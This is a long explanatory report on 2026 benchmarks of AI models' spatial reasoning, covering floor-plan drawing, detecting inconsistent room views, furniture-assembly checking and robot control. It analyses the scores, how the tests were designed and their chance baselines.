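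Better drawing could also explain some of the improvement, because a model that works out an apartment's layout correctly still loses points if it leaves a gap in a wall. Gallagher (2026), who has a background in architecture, tested 13 models on technical drawing in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*. Models released before the summer of 2026 produced crude, cartoonish drawings, and those released that summer and autumn produced far better ones. Blueprint-Bench requires much simpler drawings than an architect does, but its scores rose around the same time.

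### Why the result still counts

Even if these objections hold, the test is hard to pass by luck. Six rooms form 15 pairs, and there are 3,003 ways to choose which five pairs are connected by doorways. Someone who chose five pairs at random would score 0.21 on connections on average, and would get four or more right about one time in 59.

According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page, the scoring is deterministic, so the same plan always gets the same score. No AI model takes part in it, so a model cannot raise its score by appealing to an AI judge. For the first version, Andon Labs kept most of the apartments private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. The photographs are of real homes, and the correct plans come from the people who listed the homes.

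An agent in Blueprint-Bench also has to combine about 20 photographs into a single layout. GPT-5's largest gap to people was on MMSI-Bench, which tests this skill. Knowing typical layouts can help an agent choose between possibilities, but every model that has read about apartments can draw on the same ones, and scores still range from 0 to 0.586. Much of that range therefore probably reflects how well the models use the photographs.

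GPT-6 Astra's results fit this reading. It beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3's grid games, which give every position exactly, but scored below people on Blueprint-Bench 2, where it had to infer positions from photographs.

Training for physical tasks didn't guarantee success either. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model specialised for robotics, scored 0, the score given to any model at or below the baseline. It may have struggled with the long session, the code or the drawing rules rather than the photographs. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash also scored 0, but the later Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.336 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.386, more than GPT-5.5.

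## Same Space or Not: finding the view that contradicts the others

An agent that draws a floor plan from 20 photographs can assume they all show the same, unchanged apartment. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 questions where that assumption fails. Each question shows four views of a room, one of which contradicts the other three. People identified the contradictory view 83.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro, a variant of the model that scored 0.497 against people's 0.586 on floor plans, did so 39.7% of the time. The other five models all scored below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing.

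### Out of view or gone

The rooms are three-dimensional computer models from seven collections. For each question, a program renders three views of a room, changes something in it, and renders a fourth view from another camera position. The AI model sees the four pictures, labelled A to D, and has to identify the one that doesn't match the others and explain its choice. It is not told which view to trust or which object to check.

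In one question, a basketball is visible in views B and D but not in A or C. View C doesn't show the spot where the ball lies, so the ball may still be there. View A shows that spot empty, so A is the view that contradicts the others.

The model has to work out where in the room the ball lies and whether each camera could have seen that spot, because a list of the objects in each picture wouldn't separate A from C. It also needs both B and D, since A and B alone wouldn't show whether someone had taken the ball away or put it there.

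Cao and colleagues therefore required the changed spot to be visible in the edited view and in at least two of the others. People reviewed more than 10,000 candidate questions during development, and every question in the final set passed three checks. One reviewer compared the pictures with the answer key, and another, who hadn't seen the question before, solved it from the pictures alone. Reviewers then looked for shortcuts, such as listing the objects in each view, and rejected any question that could be solved with one.

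### Six kinds of change

The table gives the share of questions answered correctly for each kind of edit. The column for other models shows the best score among GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5.

| Edit | What changes | Questions | Astra Pro | Best other model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two objects trade places | 101 | 92.1 | 58.4 | 97.0 |
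| Detail | An object's shape, colour or identity | 101 | 83.2 | 56.4 | 97.0 |
| Mirror | The whole room is reflected | 101 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 95.0 |
| Delete | An object disappears | 101 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 98.0 |
| Move | An object stands somewhere else | 250 | 27.2 | 16.0 | 71.6 |
| Rotate | An object faces another way | 346 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 76.0 |
| **All** | | **1,000** | **39.7** | **24.2** | **83.3** |

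Astra Pro is within five points of people on swaps and 69 points behind them on rotations. Moves and rotations make up 60% of the questions, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of edits. If all six kinds of edit counted equally, Astra Pro would score 56% and people 89%.

Models have trouble detecting edits that resemble the effect of moving the camera. When someone walks around a table, every chair shifts in their view and seems to turn. To notice that one chair really has turned, they must account for the effect of their own movement. A swap is easier to detect because the two objects look different, so a viewer only has to notice that the lamp is now on the desk and the vase is by the window.

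People find moves and rotations harder too, and got about a quarter of them wrong. The human scores come from ten paid adults recruited through the AI researchers' personal networks. Each answered 100 questions, and no two people answered the same one. That is a large number of answers for a spatial benchmark, but ten people recruited this way are weak evidence about the wider population.

### Why models score below chance

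Astra Pro got 25 of the 346 rotation questions right, while random guessing would average about 86. All six models scored between 5% and 10% on rotations. GPT-5's scores just below zero on block figures could have been bad luck, but Astra Pro's rotation score is too low to be. Something in the questions leads models to choose a wrong view.

Cao and colleagues deliberately included a distractor in many questions, an unchanged view that looks different from the rest because it leaves out some objects, brings others into the frame or shows a familiar one from an unusual side. View C in the basketball question is an example. The view that looks most out of place is usually not the one that contradicts the others. A simple program that picks the picture least similar to the other three scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, depending on the image-recognition model it used, and below 10% on swaps.

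Cao and colleagues designed the distractors for the whole benchmark using findings from a trial with 100 questions and five models. Without distractors, the models' mistakes were spread about evenly across the unchanged views. With them, the distractor's share of the mistakes was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of either other unchanged view.

This makes the below-chance scores easier to interpret. A model can score 7%, worse than random guessing, because it consistently mistakes a change of viewpoint for a change in the room, and the questions are built to expose that habit. The five models in the trial are also the five that ended up below 25%. Astra Pro took the trial questions only later, so part of its lead could come from the distractors having been designed before anyone had studied its mistakes.

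People saw the same distractors and still scored 83.3%, so the gap between people and models is real. But the size of the gap reflects a search for questions that models get wrong, as it does in MMSI-Bench.

The trial also showed that the models can see the edits. For four of the six kinds of edit, all but rotations and mirrored rooms, Cao and colleagues replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view of the unchanged room and changed nothing else. Astra Pro then found every swap and deletion and nearly every change of detail, and its score on moves rose from below 30% to above 60%. Four of the other models reached at least 80% on swaps, deletions and details. The new view both removed a distraction and added a good reference picture, so it is unclear which helped more.

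### Right view, wrong reason

A model can also pick the right view for a bad reason. Cao and colleagues call an answer a "true solve" only if the explanation names a real discrepancy that is enough to justify the choice. For example, if the white cup has moved and the model picks the correct view because "the black cup moved", the answer counts towards accuracy but not as a true solve. Ten separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 screened the explanations, and a person reviewed every one and made the final decision.

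Astra Pro's accuracy falls from 39.7% to 34.9% by this standard. About one in eight of its correct choices lacked a valid reason, compared with more than one in three for the other five models combined. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on rotations, with 33 correct answers, but only four of them were true solves.

The standard helps guard against lucky guesses, but it judges the explanation a model writes, which may differ from how the model reached its answer. It also applies only to the models, since the human participants clicked on a view and gave no reasons, so 34.9% and 83.3% aren't directly comparable. Adjusting for chance gives a fairer comparison, with 19.6 for Astra Pro and 77.7 for people.

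### Advice, reconstruction and camera positions

Cao and colleagues then tried to improve Astra's performance on 100 selected questions. The "advice" in the table is a set of instructions for comparing views, including a reminder that an object's absence from a view matters only if the view shows where the object should be.

| Help given | Correct view (%) | True solve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 |
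| Advice | 40 | 23 |
| Advice, plus an instruction to describe the room in words first | 37 | 29 |
| A list of the six kinds of edit | 44 | 32 |
| Advice and the list | 48 | 34 |
| Tools for building a 3D reconstruction of the room | 47 | 34 |
| Advice and the true camera positions | 61 | 48 |

The way the questions were chosen could by itself explain why a better prompt appears to double the score. Cao and colleagues picked them by how Astra Pro had done in the main test: 12 it truly solved, 12 where it chose correctly but gave poor reasons, and 76 it got wrong. They reused those answers as the baseline. If the model's answers vary between attempts, it would get some of the 76 right on a second attempt even without the better prompt.

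The full benchmark gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. At its usual accuracy for each kind of edit, Astra Pro would score about 54% on a set with this mix. The selected questions are probably harder than average, so a plain second attempt would score somewhere between 24% and 54%. Every result without camera positions falls in that range. Cao and colleagues caution that the differences apply only to this selected set. Running the original prompt again would have shown how large the effect was.

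By contrast, when given the camera positions, Astra Pro got 14 of 20 moves right (70%, against 27% on the full benchmark) and had a valid reason every time. It got 7 of 18 rotations right (39%, against 7%). Selection can't explain gains this far above its usual rates.

Camera positions help because a model can use them to work out where an object should appear in each picture. Suppose the floor has a grid marked in metres and all the cameras face straight up the grid. A camera at (0, 0) sees a chair 45° to its right, and a camera at (4, 0) sees it 45° to its left, so the chair is at (2, 2). A third camera at (2, 0) sees the chair straight ahead, which fits. A fourth at (1, 0) should see it about 27° to the right. If that picture also shows the chair straight ahead, the chair has moved. Without the camera positions, the model has to estimate them from the walls and furniture. The positions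 help less with rotations, presumably because the model must still judge which way the chair faces in each picture.

In the reconstruction runs, Astra had to do that estimating itself, with programs it wrote on the spot. It got only three of the 20 moves and three of the 18 rotations right. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness. Astra's error in reconstructing scenes from several views was about 2.3 times that of a specialised vision program.

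Xie, Li and Meng (2026), in *Is It Still There?*, reached the same conclusion with real videos. A model watches two videos of a place, filmed at different times along different routes, and reports which objects someone has added, removed or moved. As a control, they split single videos in half and presented the halves as two visits. Nothing had changed, but the open model Qwen3.5 reported changes in 93% of the pairs, often because an object was visible in only one half.

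Xie and colleagues then used separate software to place both films in one set of 3D coordinates. For each suspected change, the software calculated where the object's location would appear in the other film and whether anything blocked the view. Without extra training, the same model then only had to check whether the object was still there, and its false alarms fell to 12%. In the basketball question, this would mean telling the model which patch of floor to look at in each view.

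### Training a small model

Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 others, with no room appearing in both groups. They trained one version on the correct letters alone and another on the letters plus short explanations of what had changed and which views showed it.

| Measure on the 201 held-out questions | No training | Answers only | Explanations and answers |
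|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, views in original order (%) | 21.9 | 33.3 | 41.8 |
| Correct, average over four orders (%) | not reported | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Correct in all four orders (%) | not reported | 3.0 | 11.9 |

Both kinds of training clearly beat no training. The advantage of explanations is 8.5 points in the original order and 3.6 points on average over four orders, but with one training run of each kind, it could be chance.

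The bottom row shows that the better version was right in all four orders on only 24 of the 201 questions (11.9%). That is far more than guessing would give, but GPT-5, which started from almost the same score on MMSI-Bench, still scored 26.1% under a similar check.

Training on explanations helped mainly with rotations, where the score rose from 32.8% to 58.2%. Moves and details didn't improve, and swaps got worse. A small model with 700 training questions therefore scores 58% on rotations, while Astra Pro scores 7%. The small model seems unlikely to understand rooms better. It had the chance to learn in training that the most unusual-looking view is usually a trap, while Astra Pro had to work that out itself. On questions with a distractor, a model that ruled out only the distractor and guessed among the other three views would score 33.3%, the same as the version trained on answers alone.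 The results neither show nor rule out that this happened.

### Other tests of agreement between views

Every picture in Same Space or Not comes from a computer model of a room, and Cao and colleagues call this the study's main limitation. Three other tests from 2026 measure the same skill with different pictures and ways of creating the contradiction.

*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash, 2026) uses 615 pairs of views from very realistic rendered rooms. In the second view, the researchers replaced one object with an image of the same object seen from a third position, so its angle no longer fits. The objects are labeled with letters, and the model has to name the one that is wrong.

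In one task from *Learning Multi-View Spatial Reasoning from Cross-View Relations* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026), several real photographs each have a coloured dot, which marks the same point in all but one.

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of real photographs and uses an image generator to add an object to one photograph in each pair. In half of the 300 pairs, both photographs show the place where the object was added, so they contradict each other. In the other half, only one photograph shows that place, so both can be true. The model must say whether each pair is consistent.

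| Test | Best general model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: which of four views is wrong | 39.7 (GPT-6 Astra Pro) | 83.3 | 25 |
| Khangaonkar and colleagues: which object is wrong | 34.2 (GPT-5) | 84.8 | 7.9 |
| Jeong and colleagues: which view has the misplaced dot | 68.6 (GPT-5) | 88.5 | 22.2 |
| Suhas and colleagues: do two views agree | 55.7 (GLM-4.6V-Flash) | not tested | 50 |

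People scored between 83% and 89% in every test they took. Models come closest to people in the test where dots mark exactly which point to compare. Models also do poorly outside rendered rooms. On pairs of real photographs, all twelve scored between 47.0% and 55.7%, which is what guessing would produce on 300 yes-or-no questions, and two of them answered "yes" every time.

A model might find a pasted object by spotting traces of editing, without considering the geometry. To check for this, Khangaonkar and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them back unaltered. GPT-5 picked the edited object 15.1% of the time, hardly more than the 13.7% it got with no editing, so the traces weren't helping it. More reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's score, which was 34.2% at its low reasoning setting and 30.2% at its high one.

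Training on these tests also produced large gains on some tasks but little or no improvement on others. Khangaonkar and colleagues raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 24.7% to 69.2% on new scenes, but a similarly trained version gained only about two points on a general test of reasoning across views. Jeong and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on 100,000 questions of several kinds. It scored 84.9% on misplaced dots, close to the human score. On a related task, finding the photograph taken at a different moment from the rest, its score fell from 45.3% to 41.2%, even though it had trained on that task too.

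### Using several views without checking them

Models do much better on questions about several views when they can assume the views agree. GPT-5.5 got 54.3% on the consistency questions in OneScene-Bench and 92.7% on the benchmark's questions about which of two objects is closer to a third. The gap is a little less dramatic than it looks, because Qwen3-VL-32B got 63.7% of those distance questions right without seeing the photographs.

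The benchmark's counting questions show the difference more clearly. Suppose one photograph shows four chairs and another shows three, and two of the chairs are in both, so the room has five. Taking the larger count gives four and adding the counts gives seven. Only matching the chairs across the photographs gives the right answer. GPT-5.5 got 70.0% on pairs where both photographs show the same objects, so that one count is enough, and 38.5% on pairs that share only some objects, as in the chair example. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 81.5% to 50.0%.

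*CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) also found low scores for combining views. Its 6,000 questions are about videos from two to eight cameras in cars, kitchens, robot workplaces and areas under surveillance, and none involves a contradiction. GPT-5.2 chose the camera with the best view of an event about 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and counted objects correctly in 27.8% of the surveillance questions.

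CrossView is weaker evidence than the other tests. It reports no human score in its main results, and a language model wrote its questions from scene records without people checking them. Oddly, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, put events in the right order in 83.2% of the surveillance questions, while GPT-5.2 did so in 21.9%. The gap could come from a pattern in the answers that matches the way one model tends to answer.

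Astra's results have the same split. On the tests that Rasheed and colleagues label "3D & Multiview Reasoning", it scored 89.6, compared with 94.1 for people, and was 12 points ahead of the next model. On Same Space or Not, Astra Pro was 44 points behind people. The comparison is loose, since the tests differ in format and the distractors were chosen to trip models up. Still, when an object such as a chair was turned round between two photographs of Cao and colleagues' rooms, Astra missed the change 93% of the time, which someone who read only the first result would not expect.

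## Flat-pack furniture: spotting a mistake and placing the parts

GPT-6 Astra Pro nearly always missed the turned chairs in Same Space or Not. A bracket screwed on backwards is also an object facing the wrong way, yet Astra found the mistake in about 80% of photographs of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture. Models from around the end of 2025 did badly on two related skills, following a build on video and working out exactly where each part goes.

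### Checking a photograph against the manual

Epoch AI published the first results of its Furniture Assembly Benchmark on 23 September 2026. The test has 60 photographs of IKEA furniture that was assembled wrongly on purpose, according to *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* on the Chinese technology news site DoNews. The model has to find the mistake by comparing the photograph with the assembly manual. Possible mistakes include a bracket facing the wrong direction and a panel fitted out of sequence (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up*, 2026). The best model of November 2025 had found 28% of the mistakes.

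On 60 photographs, 80% and 28% are about 48 and 17 correct answers. Luck could move Astra's score by about ten points either way, so it does not explain the 52-point rise. The details of the test are less certain than the scores, because the figure of 60 comes only from a DoNews item whose text, according to a notice under it, was generated by an AI model.

Neither outlet gives a human score, so Astra's 80% doesn't show that it has reached human level. It also doesn't show how often Astra would report a mistake in a correctly built shelf, since every photograph contains one. That matters to anyone who wants to use a model as a checker, because false alarms can be common. The open model that Xie and colleagues tested on pairs of videos reported changes in 93% of the pairs where nothing had changed.

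Astra may also have seen some of the furniture in its training data, since pictures of finished IKEA products are common on the web. A model trained on many pictures of a bookcase could detect that a shelf looks odd without using the manual. Running the test again without the manual would show how much this exposure helps. It is useful for a popular bookcase but wouldn't help with a cupboard from a small manufacturer.

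Even so, 80% is far higher than the 7% that Astra Pro scored on rotated objects in Same Space or Not. The manual probably accounts for much of the difference, because it shows the correct result, whereas none of the four views of a room is marked as reliable. Furniture parts also often have features that show which way round they are. For example, a backwards panel may have its unfinished edge facing outwards or its screw holes on the wrong side. Cao and colleagues also added distractors designed to mislead models, and neither account of Epoch's test mentions anything similar.

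Astra was the fastest model, with a median of about three minutes per answer, according to DoNews. Epoch AI considers that too slow for live help, gen-ai.news reports. Someone who photographed their work after each of 20 steps would spend about an hour waiting.

Epoch's researchers started with a more ambitious idea, in which a model gave instructions and they acted as its robot. Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on a Fast Company interview, describes how they tried this at a company meeting. They followed the instructions almost to the letter, and Greg Burnham, one of the researchers, recalls that the results were often chaotic. A colleague then suggested asking the AI to find mistakes instead. This is only an anecdote about an unnamed model, but it illustrates how directing a build differs from checking one, because instructions must be correct and precise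 enough for someone to carry out before there is any result to compare with the drawing.

### Following a build on video

*Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow an assembly as it happens, using multiple-choice questions about videos of people building real furniture. The questions cover which parts touch, the order in which they go together, what connects to what at the end, and which piece at one moment is the same piece later. One of the four question groups, with 103 items, is about when particular connections happen.

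*Flat-Pack Bench* notes in its abstract that most video tests involve things that are easy to name, such as animals, people or household objects. Furniture parts are harder to tell apart in words. A table's four legs may be identical, so "the leg" doesn't distinguish the first one attached from the third. A viewer has to track each leg by where it was and what happened to it.

People answered more than 94% of the questions correctly, while the best of about two dozen AI systems got about 41%, according to *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*, a news item from the radio station 101.5 The Fox. Many of the systems, which included GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, barely beat random guessing. If every question had four options, the chance-adjusted scores would be about 92 for people and 21 for the best system. Part of the gap may arise because most models receive only a limited number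 of stills from a video.

A model that also uses the manual has to match its drawings to what the camera shows. Liu (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, found that models fail to match a diagram to the right part of a video, even though they do well when both images are of the same kind. Liu attributes the failure to the vision encoder, which represents a line drawing and video of the same step so differently that the language model can't easily connect them.

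Epoch's test also requires matching a drawing to a photograph, which Astra usually manages. Its vision encoder may be better. It may also avoid comparing the pictures directly by describing both in words, for example by noting that the grooved edge faces the back in the drawing and then looking for the groove in the photograph. Three minutes of reasoning per answer would be enough time for that, but OpenAI doesn't publish the reasoning, so this is a guess.

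### Giving exact positions

A robot attaching a table leg needs to know exactly where the leg goes and which way it should face. Engineers call this the part's 6D pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. A test of pose prediction typically gives the model the shape of each part, often as a cloud of points on its surface, and compares the predicted pose with the true one.

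AssemLM, which Jing and colleagues introduced in April 2026, is a multimodal language model specialised for robotic assembly. Wizwand's leaderboard of published results, *Structural Furniture Assembly on IKEA All categories*, compares it with three other systems. The figures for individual types of furniture come from Wizwand's *Structural Furniture Assembly on IKEA Desk category* and *Structural Furniture Assembly on IKEA Bench category*.

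| System | Position error | Shape error | Success, all furniture (%) | Success, desks (%) | Success, benches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemLM | 0.026 | 0.021 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| TwoByTwo | 0.201 | 0.222 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.297 | 0.516 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

The position error is a root mean square error. In its usual form, for one part, it is

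position error = √( ((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)² + (ẑ − z)²) / 3 )

where (x, y, z) is the true position and (x̂, ŷ, ẑ) the predicted one. If a model puts a table leg 3 centimetres too far to the right and 4 centimetres too far forward, at the correct height, the error is √((9 + 16 + 0) / 3), or 2.9 centimetres. Researchers in this field usually rescale every item to a standard size. The formula averages over three directions, so the distance between the true and predicted positions is √3 times the error, as with the table leg, which is 5 centimetres out of place. If the standard size is one unit across, AssemLM's error is like putting a part about 5 centimetres out of place on a desk a metre wide, and GPT-5.2's is like putting it 37 centimetres out.

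The shape error, or shape Chamfer distance, compares the finished objects as wholes. A program scatters points over the surface of the predicted assembly (A) and of the correct one (B), finds the nearest neighbour of each point on the other surface, and averages the distances in both directions:

shape error = (1/|A|) Σ min ‖a − b‖ + (1/|B|) Σ min ‖b − a‖

The first sum runs over the points a in A and the second over the points b in B. Some versions square the distances. This measure doesn't penalise a model for swapping two identical legs, which is sensible, because the table comes out the same. But a small part in the wrong place barely changes the error. If a part with 5% of the surface points is 20 centimetres off, the shape error rises by at most 2 centimetres.

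The success rate is the share of predictions whose error stays below a limit that Wizwand's tables don't give. The rates depend on that limit, so AssemLM's 81% and GPT-5.2's 5% mean little as absolute figures. The gap between them is more reliable, because GPT-5.2's position error is eight times AssemLM's, and a slightly looser limit would not have accepted its placements.

Specialisation alone doesn't explain AssemLM's success. TwoByTwo, an earlier method for fitting pairs of everyday objects together, did about as badly as GPT-5.2. The three weak systems rank differently on desks than on benches, so the small differences among them are probably noise.

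The comparison may put the general models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-V3.2 takes only text, so the shapes must have reached it in written form, perhaps as lists of coordinates. In the maze tests, the way researchers wrote out a grid could more than halve a model's score, and hundreds of coordinates for a table leg are much less convenient to work with than a grid of letters. All four results date from April 2026 and presumably come from the AssemLM paper, whose team had more reason to get good results from their own model than from its rivals. GPT-5.2 is also nine months older than Astra, which isn't on the list.

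### One domain, three kinds of answer

All three tests involve flat-pack furniture, but their tasks differ. The table's column for older models shows the best general-purpose model on the first two tests and GPT-5.2 on the third.

| Task | What the model gets | What it has to produce | Older models | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the mistake (Epoch AI) | A photograph and the manual | The mistake | 28% | 80% | No score reported |
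| Following the build (Chetan and colleagues) | A video and a list of answers | One of the answers | About 41% | Not tested | Above 94% |
| Placing the parts (Jing and colleagues) | The parts to assemble | Exact positions and orientations | 4.8% | Not tested | No score reported |

The percentages can't be compared directly, because guessing can raise a multiple-choice score but hardly ever produces a correct pose. No model took all three tests either, so Astra's 80% and GPT-5.2's 4.8% don't show that finding mistakes is easier than placing parts. The difference could come from the nine months between the models.

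The older models allow a fairer comparison, since they date from about the same period. They did poorly on all three tasks, and only the first has a published score for Astra. Performance on the other two may have improved as much. Models' floor plans got much better during 2026, which suggests that they got better at combining pictures in general. But Astra did poorly at judging distances and reconstructing scenes, which suggests it would also struggle with exact placement. Astra would probably score well above 41% at following a build but place parts far less precisely than AssemLM, at least without measuring software.

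### From one step to a finished piece

Researchers had already used LEGO to study assembly as a sequence of steps. *LEGO-Puzzles* (2025) has 1,100 questions about pictures in 11 tasks, and a separate set in which the model plans up to eight building steps. The strongest of the 29 models tested were at least 20% behind people on the basic questions. In EASI, GPT-5 was far behind people on paper folding, a related skill.

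Ordinary LEGO bricks are simpler to place than furniture parts because they fit only at certain points on a grid of studs. *Brick-Composer* (2026) tests whether models can choose the right brick from a varied set and work out where it goes. It still describes estimating a part's pose and carrying out the movement as the two main remaining obstacles in robotic assembly.

Errors add up over a build. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes eight steps without a mistake only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If a checker as good as Astra caught four out of five mistakes and someone corrected those, only 4% of steps would stay wrong, and 72% of eight-step builds would come out right (0.96⁸). This assumes that the checker raises no false alarms, which Epoch's test doesn't measure, and that it sees each mistake before the next part covers it.

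Researchers also cannot calculate the success rate of a whole build by multiplying the scores for its stages. *AssemState* (2026) separately tests whether a model can work out from the manual which parts go together and whether it can work out where a part goes. In the first test, the model gets drawings with the relevant parts already marked. In the second, it gets the correct operation for the step. Testing the abilities separately shows which one is weak, but in a real build, errors from the first stage would carry into the second.

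Furniture is also one of the easier things to assemble. Li (2026) notes in *AssemblyBench* that manufacturers design furniture parts to be easy to tell apart and draw them clearly, because most people who assemble them are inexperienced. Industrial machinery is not designed this way. In one of Li's examples, the parts include a guide rod and a support rod, which are easier to confuse than a table leg and a tabletop.

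## Language models steering robots

Working out where a table leg belongs is a different skill from putting it there, and a robot needs both. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its demonstrations included 3D models Astra had built of a house and a car transmission. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how these led people to ask whether Astra could also control a robot. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, which went well after five rounds. By November 2026, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was completing 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated humanoid and about 41% of attempts with real arms on a different set of tasks.

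### Pictures in, commands out

A language model controls a robot through a loop. Software sends the model the task, a camera image and usually a record of earlier steps. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and sends back a new image. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit.

Language models can control robots in different ways, and *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on several robot bodies. The model can send low-level movement commands itself, which for an arm usually means seven numbers per step: three to shift the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. It can write a program that reads the sensors and drives the motors. It can give instructions to a robot policy, a separate neural network already trained to produce coordinated movements. Or it can train such a policy from scratch.

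Language models are too slow to steer some robots directly. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models that Berman and colleagues tested managed fewer than one every two seconds, even without reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra tried to steer a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). An arm bolted to a table won't fall over between commands, so the model can name a position for the hand and leave standard software to calculate the joint angles.

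How a language model controls a robot can matter more than which model is used. On simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the best model in the July tests, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time with low-level commands. Every model did far better when it supervised a robot policy called MolmoAct, accepting or changing the movements that MolmoAct proposed. But MolmoAct did even better on these familiar tasks without a supervisor, partly because the models overrode it when they should have left it alone.

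### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released AA-Robotics-Sim on 25 November 2026. In it, models control a simulated robot by writing and running code in coding tools. The robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. It keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then faces ten further scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, starting each from a fresh copy of those files. A full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer.

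Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 71.0, with 61 full successes in 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. Astra's lead is too large to attribute to chance, while the other two performed about equally. Failed episodes earned about a quarter of the available points on average for all three models, so Astra leads because it completes more tasks, and it gets no further than the others on the tasks it fails.

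The results vary much more between tasks than between models.

| Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a goal | The robot arrives without moving a package | Every model, every time |
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the melody | GPT-6.2 Astra 10 of 10 |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor | A part sits fully in place on a cart that the conveyor brings | GPT-6.2 Astra 10 of 10 |
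| Chess, box to shelf, pouring water through a dripper, watering plants | The right end state, with limits on spilled water | GPT-6.2 Astra 16 to 21 of 40 |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack | 5 of 90 for all models together |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model got a single item in |

The figure for the four middle tasks is Astra's 61 successes minus those on the other tasks. It is a range because Astra may have loaded some dishes.

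Astra scored perfectly on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, where the objects are rigid and the difficulty is largely in working out what to do and where. Clothes have no fixed shape, and a plate has to go into a rack at the right angle without slipping. The pattern suggests that handling objects is the bigger obstacle, but success counts can't confirm it, because a robot that misjudges the rack's position and one that drops the plate are both counted as failures.

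The models probably contributed little to the perfect walking results, because lower-level software was probably doing the balancing. In July, none of the models that Berman and colleagues tested could get the same humanoid to stand up from the floor even once, but four months later every model got it to walk every time.

The leaderboard scores alone don't show how much practice helped, because they were all measured after it. Berman and colleagues tested the effect of practice on a simpler problem. A model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all the movement commands for a robot dog in advance, without a camera. Models generally struggled at first but improved with practice, and Mythos Preview needed only one practice run. On a longer and harder course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 finished even after 20 runs. They had learned one sequence of commands but still couldn't plan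 a new route. The new scenes in AA-Robotics-Sim guard against that kind of memorising, although the goal stays the same from practice to test.

Artificial Analysis' summary of the results includes no score for people steering the same robot through the same software, so Astra's 61% can't be compared with a human score. People almost never fail to load a dishwasher by hand, but they might also do badly if they had to type code to control a three-fingered robot.

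### Real arms

AA-Robotics-Sim followed AA-Robotics v0.1, an October 2026 preview in which models controlled physical robot arms in Artificial Analysis' laboratory. The robotics company XDOF has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on real arms. Its test, Ember-0, has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. People label the steps, failed grasps and collisions.

量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at robot tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Some of the tasks require spatial or physical reasoning, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach, or finding a marker pen hidden behind something. The new model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

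The gap between 61% in simulation and 41% on hardware doesn't isolate the effect of moving to the real world, because the two tests used different tasks and different robots. With soft objects, the hardware result was the better one, since the model that spread out a real T-shirt got no simulated laundry into the machine. Measuring the effect would require running the same tasks on the same robot in both settings.

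In smaller trials in September, success depended heavily on how much precision the task required. GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, 机器之心 reports.

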